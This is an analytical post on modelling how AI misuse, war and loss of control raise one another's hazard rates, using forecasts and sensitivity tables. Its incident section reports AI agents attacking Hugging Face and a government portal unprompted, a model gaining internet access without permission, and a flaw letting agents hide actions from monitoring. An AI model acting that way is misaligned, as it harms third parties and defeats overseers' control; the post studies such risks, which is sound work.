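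Cotton-Barratt suggests that, without any theory, one might think AI is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Even that would be alarming, because the average of the two rates is about five times the present rate. In the earlier example, uncertainty about whether a war would raise or lower risk increased the total risk for the same reason.

Events in 2026 offer some support for both sides. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the two leaders praised each other and promised more cooperation on AI, though they announced no major breakthrough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The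 Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump feels freer to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. In the bargaining model, however, the country that expects to fall behind has a reason to strike early. American confidence is therefore reassuring only if the Chinese government doubts that the United States is ahead, or does not expect the gap to matter much.

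Cotton-Barratt leaves out wars that a misaligned AI starts. Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to them, with AI systems of roughly human-level power as one of the parties. He argues that people would struggle to measure the AI systems' strength, and that any agreement could break down as the systems grew more capable. The two sides might also struggle to agree on limits on the fighting, because AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory to spare in return for humans sparing theirs. His remedies include capping increases in AI capabilities and giving AI systems political rights. A war started by a misaligned AI would belong to both the war route and the loss-of-control route, so a modeler would have to assign it to one or count it twice.

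### From misuse to war

A misuse event could lead to war if the victim blames the wrong country. Suppose a criminal group uses AI to shut down a power grid. The government may have only hours to decide who did it, and a rival state with similar capabilities is an obvious suspect. According to 80,000 Hours, Cold War decision-makers were more likely to interpret false alarms as hostile when tensions were high. Leaders may likewise be quicker to blame a rival for an attack when relations are already bad, so the same attack could have a much larger hazard multiplier in a tense year than in a calm one.

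In the Global Challenges Foundation's survey, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes the next step. Modern weapons depend on satellites and computer networks, some of which serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack on a network can therefore look like preparation for something worse. Some nuclear-armed states have also widened the circumstances in which they would consider using nuclear weapons to include non-nuclear strategic attacks. Wan adds that governments have little shared experience of such situations and few agreed rules about what counts as escalation.

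Wan's recent cases are less conclusive than his argument. In February 2022, a cyberattack that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed on Russia disrupted satellite internet across Ukraine. But the attack came on the eve of a full-scale invasion, so it was part of the war rather than its cause. AI-generated content spread during the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and analysts whom Wan quotes describe such disinformation as an attempt to push both governments towards belligerence. This is evidence of the campaigns' purpose, but it doesn't show that they made either government more belligerent.

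In June 2025, a Ukrainian drone attack damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. Wan warns that the result could have been catastrophic if Russia had seen the attack as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken those forces. No catastrophe followed, which could mean that the world narrowly escaped one or that leaders are slow to escalate even under severe provocation, and a single case is not enough to tell which.

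None of these cases involved a private group misusing AI, and in none of them did a government go to war because it had misidentified an attacker. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

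Misuse could also bring rivals together. Criminals who hack infrastructure or try to make biological weapons threaten both China and the United States, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists both dangers among the two countries' shared concerns. An attack that clearly came from a common enemy might improve relations, but the danger is greatest when nobody can tell who the attacker is.

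### From misuse to loss of control

A serious attack might lead a government to take emergency powers. The government could then put AI development under a small group of officials, suspend outside review, or give defensive AI systems wide permissions because human operators react too slowly. The attack could also damage the institutions that would otherwise notice a dangerous system and shut it down. Each of these would make a later loss of control more likely.

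The same attack might instead lead a government to license powerful models, restrict access to them and require better monitoring. Some of these measures would protect against loss of control as well as misuse. Both stories are speculation so far. The Department of War memorandum is only weak evidence for the first, because it is a response to military rivalry rather than an attack.

There is somewhat better evidence of how one company responds to the prospect of misuse. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its Astra model was the first to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model at this level. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, lists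 sandboxes, monitoring and safeguards that block certain actions among the company's protections, and covers both misuse and misalignment.

When safeguards overlap in this way, those adopted for fear of misuse can also reduce the hazard of losing control. But an attacker who disabled the monitoring would weaken both kinds of protection at once, as in the common-shock model.

### An alignment incident in practice

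An incident in 2026 provides a real test case for the last of the three trigger events. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two days later, it restarted its largest planned training run.

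On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access without permission, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Late that month it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the update was not good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

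The second pause was also short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the restart date as 1 October, eleven days after the incident. Before restarting, OpenAI let teams of agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and blocked internet access for models in training. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after holding back the previous version.

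| Response | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Pause in some training after the July attack | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| Pause in training the most capable models after 20 September | Less than two weeks |
| Decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released a successor after nearly two months |
| No internet access for models in training | Since 1 October, with no announced end |
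| Outside assessors working inside OpenAI | Began in November |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September, with important details still open in November |

The pauses ended within weeks, but some changes in practice may last much longer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces agreements under which four outside organisations examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their access to training data, source code and unreleased models, and to the researchers responsible for them. OpenAI links this work to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies. A model that includes these responses would need two protective effects, one that fades within a month or so and one that might persist for years.

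It is less clear whether the lasting changes work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported in October that an earlier review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The measures taken after July were not enough to prevent the September incident, which came just over three weeks after the largest run restarted.

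Commercial pressure also remained. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in a heated battle, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. California sued OpenAI the same month. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents of "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety.

By late November, some people inside the companies wanted to go further. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article based on reporting by Axios, describes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who think some unreleased models are harder to control than earlier ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Anthropic had delayed one stage of training to strengthen safety. Neither company had announced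 a general halt.

One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories. This would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house does not eliminate the risk. It could also make loss of control more likely if fewer outsiders could examine the strongest systems, so a response that lowers one hazard may raise another.

### Did the incidents bring war closer?

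An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers can look like a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had also hacked an Australian government data portal, which caused no military crisis between the United States and Australia, who are allies. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, asked what would have happened if the agents had hacked sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that the hack was not a deliberate attack.

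The United States and China took a precaution against this in September, when they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that the channel's value depends on how the text defines an incident and who answers at each end. Two months later, the US treasury secretary told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

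It is hard to tell how much of this the incidents caused. The Shenzhen summit was the third between Trump and Xi that year, so the governments were talking anyway, and AI capabilities would have grown quickly even if no agent had escaped. Trump had also refused to slow development. At the November meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he added that AI has some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". A government can therefore respond to an incident by preparing for the next one and still be just as eager to build stronger systems.

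The incidents may have slightly reduced the danger of misuse. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in a widely used data compression tool, and the tool's developers released corrected versions, so attackers have one fewer opportunity. But anyone paying attention to the July attack learned what AI agents can do.

### How much can a few survivable incidents show?

Four months without a catastrophe after the July attack provide almost no evidence about its effect on the hazard rate. Using the running example's illustrative numbers, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the attack raised the annual hazard rate from 0.005 to 0.03 or left it at 0.005. The chance of a catastrophe within four months is 1.0 percent if the rate rose and 0.2 percent if it didn't. After four months without one, the probability that the attack raised the rate falls only from 50 to 49.8 percent.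 If nothing else changed, it would take about 118 years without a catastrophe to bring that probability down to 5 percent.

The number of incidents is also a poor guide, because a company that searches harder finds more. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it did so after a broad review that followed the July attack. The count could therefore rise while its systems become safer. A second incident also doesn't show that the first one caused it. Both may have come from the same weaknesses in training, in which case the July attack revealed a danger that already existed. OpenAI's account of the attack includes a section on misalignment in training and evaluation, which is consistent with this explanation.

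People also can learn from an incident only if some of them survive it. The responses of 2026 followed events that did limited harm, in peacetime, at a company that was able to stop for a few weeks. They are fair evidence that such events produce some caution, but poor evidence of what the same company would do during a war or after an attack that had killed thousands of people.

Liao, speaking about military AI, expects fatal mistakes to happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, the protective effect of small incidents soon fades, and only a very large one would have a lasting effect. That would be a poor safety mechanism, because the world is less likely to recover from a larger event.

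### The links compared

| Link | Likely effect on the hazard | Strength of evidence | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| War to loss of control | Raises it | Moderate for haste, weak for what follows from it | Whether people would blame the enemy or the technology |
| AI progress to war | Probably raises it | Weak, mostly theory | Whether fast change undermines deterrence before AI tools can help to keep the peace |
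| Misuse to war | Probably raises it | Weak, with no case of a war that began this way | Whether governments could identify the attacker in time |
| Misuse to loss of control | Unclear | Very weak | Whether emergency measures would tighten control of AI or remove oversight |
| Alignment incident to loss of control | Lowers it for a while, then unclear | Moderate for a short period of caution, weak for anything longer | Whether outside assessment can withstand commercial pressure |
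| Alignment incident to war | Unclear | Weak | Whether the US-China channel would work in a real crisis |
| Alignment incident to misuse | Unclear | Very weak | Whether developers repair flaws faster than attackers learn from the publicity |

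## Which numbers does such a model need, and where could they come from?

Verdicts such as "probably raises it" are not enough to run a multi-state model. The modeler has to express each link as a number with a unit of time. For three kinds of trigger event, the eight-state model needs 32 of them:

| Kind of number | How many | Why that many |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rates | 12 | Each of the three events can happen in the four states where it is not already in effect |
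| Hazard rates of catastrophe | 8 | Each survivable state has one |
| Recovery rates | 12 | The effects of each event can end in the four states where they are present |

A modeler who also wants to know whether misuse, war or loss of control causes the catastrophe must split each of the eight hazard rates into three, which brings the total to 48. This count assumes that every rate is constant. If a rate changes over time, the modeler must also choose how it changes, and even steady doubling requires a doubling time.

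Few experts could give 32 separate estimates with any confidence. One way to need fewer is to assume that a trigger event multiplies another event's rate by the same factor whatever else has happened, and that each kind of trigger event has a single recovery rate. After a misuse event and a war, the rates are then

hazard rate of catastrophe = h0 × kM × kW

rate of alignment incidents = aA × mM × mW

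Here kM and kW are the factors by which a misuse event and a war multiply the hazard of catastrophe, aA is the baseline rate of alignment incidents, and mM and mW are the factors by which the same two events multiply that rate. Sixteen numbers are now enough: three trigger rates, one baseline hazard, three multipliers for catastrophe, six multipliers for the effect of each kind of trigger event on the rates of the other two, and three recovery rates.

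The shortcut rules out some plausible cases. If a war and a misuse event are each harmless alone, with multipliers of 1, they must also be harmless together under the model. The shortcut also excludes hazards that add instead of multiplying, and it requires a laboratory's monitoring to be repaired as quickly during a war as in peacetime, which is hard to believe. A modeler who doubts one of these assumptions can restore the one or two numbers it removed without going back to all 32.

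### What counts as a war?

A forecaster needs a definition of "war" to estimate its rate. The forecasting group Samotsvety collected estimates from seven of its members for various calamities, each defined as causing more than a million direct deaths in any one year of the next ten. One forecaster put the chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan at 15 percent, but the chance that such a conflict would kill that many people at only about 40 percent. That gives about a 6 percent chance of a conflict that deadly, so applying the death threshold lowers this forecaster's trigger rate by a factor of about two and a half.

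For a model of AI risk, the lower threshold may be better. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips and end cooperation between the United States and China on AI long before it killed a million people. But many wars that kill a million people might have no effect on AI development.

Samotsvety's categories also overlap. If an army used a biological weapon invented by an AI system in a third world war, the event would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. This is reasonable for a list of separate forecasts, but a modeler who used the list as a table of trigger rates would count the same event three times.

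### Turning forecasts into annual rates

Forecasters usually give a probability by a certain date, and the model needs a rate. Matt Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, works through the conversion in detail. He wanted to know whether faster science is still desirable if it brings forward the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. His source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists debated long-run dangers with superforecasters, people who have done well at predicting events over short periods. Among other things, the participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. These are the median answers and the annual rates that Clancy derived from them:

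| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Chance by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Chance by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Annual rate, 2023 to 2030 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| Annual rate, 2030 to 2050 | 0.06% | 0.35% |
| Annual rate, 2050 to 2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The conversion works because cumulative hazards can be subtracted. The experts' probability of 8 percent by 2050 corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.0834, and their 1.22 percent by 2030 corresponds to 0.0123. The difference is 0.0711 over 20 years, which averages about 0.0036 a year.

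Forecasts for three dates show roughly how the annual rate changes over time, which a forecast for a single date can't show. Someone who knew only the experts' forecast of 10.25 percent by 2100 would calculate an average of about 0.14 percent a year. That is less than half the rate their forecasts imply for the years before 2050 and nearly three times the rate for the years after. Clancy warns that the evidence for a rise and fall is weak, because there were only 14 biosecurity experts and the changes are small compared with the spread of their answers.

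He then turns the forecasts into a model with two levels of danger. Engineered pandemics happen at a baseline rate until the world enters a "time of perils", a period of new biological dangers, when the rate jumps. For superforecasters, the best fit is a jump from 0.04 to 0.08 percent a year in 2038. For the experts, it is a jump from 0.18 to 0.53 percent a year in 2037. (A table and some later steps use 0.58 instead of 0.53, which makes little difference to the result.) In a multi-state model, these jumps would be multipliers of about two and three on the rate of misuse events, although the cause is a new technology and not a trigger event.

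Clancy assumes how many people each size of pandemic would kill and arrives at an "annual peril rate" of 0.0021 percent for superforecasters and 0.0385 percent for the experts. He estimates that the lower rate is like having one additional pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021 every 48 years, and the higher rate is like having one every two and a half years.

The peril rate is the increase in one person's annual chance of dying, though its name could lead a modeler to mistake it for the hazard rate of an irreversible catastrophe. Clancy estimates that hazard rate separately. Once the time of perils begins, it is about 0.0002 percent a year based on the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.0228 percent based on the experts'. The two groups differ by a factor of about 20 on deaths and about 140 on extinction.

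Clancy's rates also apply only to worlds that AI has not transformed. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, which Clancy takes as a sign of transformative AI. He assumes that no engineered pandemic has occurred in worlds where this has happened or where humanity has died out for another reason. He therefore raises the experts' forecast for 2100 from 10.25 to 14.6 percent to estimate the risk in a world that continues much as now. This adjustment is somewhat too large, since a pandemic could come before the transformation. Treating the two as competing risks with constant rates gives about 12 percent. A larger problem for a modeler of AI catastrophe is that Clancy's rates leave out the worlds the model is meant to describe.

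It is also unclear which group to believe. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* evaluates forecasts on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions. Superforecasters had given AI progress on four benchmarks an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from specialists. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so the record so far does not help to choose between hazard rates that differ by a factor of 140.

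### How often do wars break out?

Samotsvety's aggregate forecast for a war with more than a million deaths in a year is 23 percent in its main table and 25 percent in its discussion. Spread over ten years, these probabilities correspond to hazard rates of 0.026 and 0.029 per year. The running example's trigger rate of 0.02 is close to these rates by coincidence.

Stephen Clare based his 2022 model of great-power war on the historical record instead. The great powers have fought each other about twice a century, which implies a 2 percent chance of war each year. At that rate, the 77 years of peace after 1945 had a 21 percent chance of occurring. Clare assigns a 35 percent probability to this rate still holding and 65 percent to war having become less likely. He estimates a 45 percent chance of a great-power war by 2100, up from 35 percent in an earlier essay.

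Spread evenly, 45 percent is a rate of about 0.8 percent a year, less than a third of Samotsvety's. Part of the gap is due to definitions, because Samotsvety's forecasters counted wars between any parties. Clare's rate also isn't constant. His figures imply about 0.4 percent a year if war has become rarer, so the average over his two hypotheses is about 1 percent today, and it falls with each year of peace.

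One Samotsvety forecaster gave superintelligence a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million-death war at about 60 percent if it arrives and perhaps 25 percent if it does not. The ratio of the two war probabilities is 2.4, and the ratio of the corresponding cumulative hazards, 0.916 and 0.288, is 3.2. If the rate of war stays normal until superintelligence arrives, the hazard multiplier that applies afterwards must be larger than both ratios, because the 60 percent also covers the years before arrival. The multiplier is 5.4 if superintelligence arrives in year 5 and about 12 if it arrives in year 8.

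Even this may get the timing of the danger wrong, because on the bargaining account of war, a rival has the strongest reason to attack *before* the other side's superintelligence is ready. The forecaster also expressed uncertainty about the 25 percent and noted that a takeover by a misaligned AI might be hard to classify.

### A multiplier from a model of great-power war

Clare's 2022 model comes closer than most to the number that matters here, the effect of a war on later catastrophe. It follows several paths from great-power conflict to existential disaster. On the most important one, somebody invents a new military technology of great destructive power, somebody uses it, and the result is irreversible. Clare gives ranges for worlds with and without a great-power war this century:

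| | Without a war | With a war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the technology, if it exists | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| Existential catastrophe, if someone uses it | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |
| Product of the midpoints | 1.3% | 6.4% |

War therefore makes catastrophe about five times as likely. Most of the increase comes from the chance that someone uses the technology, which is 2.9 times as high if there is a war. The rest comes from the worse consequences of use.

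The factor of five depends on taking the middle of each range. The low ends give a factor of 30, and the high ends give a factor of 4. For ranges as wide as 0.1 to 15 percent, many analysts would prefer the geometric midpoint (the square root of the product of the two ends), which gives a factor of 11.

Whichever factor a modeler picks, it is a ratio of two probabilities for the rest of the century, whereas a hazard multiplier is a ratio of two rates at the same moment. A war does not raise the hazard in the years before it, so the rate afterwards must rise by a larger factor than the probability for the century does. If the technology exists throughout the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the baseline hazard is constant, and the war comes halfway through, then turning 1.3 percent into 6.4 percent requires the war to multiply the hazard rate by 9 if its effects are permanent, or by about 63 if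 they last only five years. The war adds 0.053 to the cumulative hazard in both cases, so Clare's ranges cannot be used to distinguish a long, mild rise in the hazard from a short, severe one.

The same mistake is easy to make with the running example. In that example, a trigger event multiplies the hazard rate by six, but it raises the average probability of catastrophe over 20 years only from 9.5 to 30.0 percent, a factor of 3.2. Using 3.2 as the hazard multiplier would give a total of 12.7 percent instead of 16.3.

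Clare warns readers not to rely on these numbers. He has no academic background in international relations, and he expects some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten as research continues. Several academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model because it leaves out feedback loops, such as new weapons making countries more hostile. He also left out the effect of international tension without war, which he found too uncertain to quantify. Over 99 percent of the risk in the model involves future military technology, a category that includes much besides AI. A factor of five for all such weapons could be far from the right factor for losing control of an AI system.

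There is little evidence on how long the damage lasts. Clare mentions research on Vietnam that found no difference in economic development, 27 years after the war, between areas that American bombers had hit heavily and other areas. This is encouraging about roads and incomes, but the recovery rate in a model of AI risk describes how quickly inspections, agreements between governments and the staff of safety teams return, which could take a year or never happen.

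### Asking for the multiplier directly

A better method is to ask experts for the same annual risk twice, with and without the event. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

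Both figures are for a single year, so their ratio of five is almost exactly a hazard multiplier. The study also provides estimates for a protective multiplier. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, that estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

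These are still opinions, but the experts were answering the right question. They were much worse at predicting the date of the change. Most thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests found that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a second estimate, based on case studies and expert judgment. In its summary, a certain increase in the number of science graduates able to make such viruses, along with help in planning attacks, raises the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. In the PDF of the report, the chance rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The PDF's rates are at least 50 percent higher, but the multipliers are similar, at 6 and 6.7. Experts may find it easier to agree on how much something increases a danger than on how large the danger is, though two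 versions of one report are weak evidence for this.

Nobody seems to have asked the equivalent question about war and loss of control. It would need to specify a year for each. For example, if a war between the United States and China begins in 2030, what is the chance of permanently losing control of AI in 2032, and what is that chance if there is no war? Forecasters would have to answer both parts assuming that no catastrophe has happened before 2032.

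### The baseline hazard

Many estimates of the overall danger from AI give no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, but the question set no time limit. A 5 percent probability is a hazard rate of 0.0026 a year if the researchers were thinking of the next 20 years, and 0.0005 if they meant the next hundred. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects similar statements, such as 20 percent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As quoted there, neither includes a date.

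These estimates also already include the effects of wars and misuse, so entering one as the baseline would count the coupling twice. A modeler with an overall estimate of 16.3 percent over 20 years might convert it to a constant rate of 0.0089 a year, enter this as the baseline hazard, and then add trigger events at 0.02 a year with a multiplier of six. The total would then be about 26 percent. To avoid this, the modeler has to find the baseline hazard that gives 16.3 percent with the trigger events included, which is 0.005.

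There have been no AI catastrophes, so past data can only put an upper limit on the hazard rate, and that limit is loose. If AI systems have been powerful enough to be dangerous for four years, the absence of a catastrophe is compatible, by the usual 5 percent standard, with any rate up to 0.75 a year. Almost nobody believes the rate is higher than that. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that near-term catastrophe deserves a low probability because, after 60 years of research, nobody had seen AI that recursively improves itself or strategically works against its makers. The paper is right that the absence of these early steps is evidence, and they are easier to observe than catastrophes. But its data stop in 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Also, for most of the 60 years, programs were too weak to do any of this, so those years provide little evidence about the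 hazard from current ones.

### Which number matters most?

With no good source for any of the inputs, it helps to know which errors would do the most damage. The running example gives 16.3 percent over 20 years. This table shows the total after halving or doubling one input at a time:

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate (0.02) | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| Elevated hazard (0.03) | 12.5% | 21.9% |
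| Baseline hazard (0.005), elevated hazard unchanged | 12.6% | 23.2% |
| Baseline hazard, multiplier of six unchanged | 8.7% | 28.6% |

Recovery after five years on average lowers the total to 12.4 percent, about as much as halving the elevated hazard would without recovery. The total also then depends less on the elevated hazard, since halving it gives 10.7 percent and doubling it gives 15.3 percent.

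The baseline hazard has the largest effect, at least when the modeler defines the second state's hazard as a multiple of it, because changing the baseline then changes the hazard in both states. Other numbers may still be better subjects for new research, since many people already study the baseline, and the two groups in the 2022 tournament remained far apart on long-run risks after months of debate.

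The hazard multiplier probably deserves more effort than the trigger rate for war. The trigger rate can be estimated from centuries of history, and moving from Clare's 0.0078 to Samotsvety's 0.029 in the running example changes the total from 12.4 to 18.7 percent. People disagree even about whether a war would raise or lower the hazard. If a war made survivors careful and cut the hazard to a fifth, the total would be 8.2 percent, while a multiplier of nine, the permanent version of Clare's factor, would give 19.4 percent. The rest of the example is invented, so none of these totals is an estimate. Whether preventing a war would improve AI safety also depends on the multiplier, and a better baseline estimate cannot show this. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the multiplier, so we could learn a lot from the first careful attempts.

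Researchers could test some of this work against events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of which kinds of forecaster do best. Researchers could add questions about the links, such as whether, if a military crisis breaks out next year, the leading companies will publish fewer safety tests before releasing a model than they did the year before. The answer would show whether haste spreads from governments to laboratories as the argument about war assumes, though it would not give a hazard rate for catastrophe.

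### Guesses in mathematical dress

A sceptic may object that the trigger rate and the multiplier are both guesses, the second about a world nobody has seen, and that a matrix exponential turns them into "16.3 percent", which looks like a measurement. *Humanity in the Age of AI* calls the whole discussion of existential risk in 2025 speculative ideology. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* advocates these models but concedes part of the objection. It describes choosing how each risk changes over time as "half art and half science", and calls such assumptions contentious and even political.

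The post replies that everybody who gives a probability for the century already makes such assumptions, usually without noticing, and that writing down the rates lets people see exactly where they disagree. Suppose one analyst accepts the running example, while another thinks that trigger events have no effect and that the hazard is a constant 0.0089 a year. Both estimate a 16.3 percent risk over 20 years, so in a survey they would appear to agree. But the first would expect preventing every trigger event to lower the risk to 9.5 percent, and the second would expect no change. The digits after the decimal point are meaningless here, but the disagreement about the multiplier would affect how a government spends money.

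Clancy's work is a less artificial case. His superforecasters and experts differ about twentyfold on how many people engineered pandemics will kill. In his model, faster science is worth the danger as long as the added risk of death stays below roughly 0.15 percent a year. Both groups' estimates are well below that, so their disagreement about deaths doesn't change the answer. Their disagreement about extinction can change it, because on the experts' figures faster science could be a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future highly enough.

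The reply works only if people state their inputs before they see the total, because a modeler with 16 numbers to adjust can reach almost any answer and then defend each number as reasonable. People also can't detect a missing state or a wrong definition from the equations, and two people who make the same mistake won't disagree about it. Finding a disagreement doesn't settle it either. Clancy's two groups had read each other's arguments before they gave forecasts of extinction that differed by a factor of 140.
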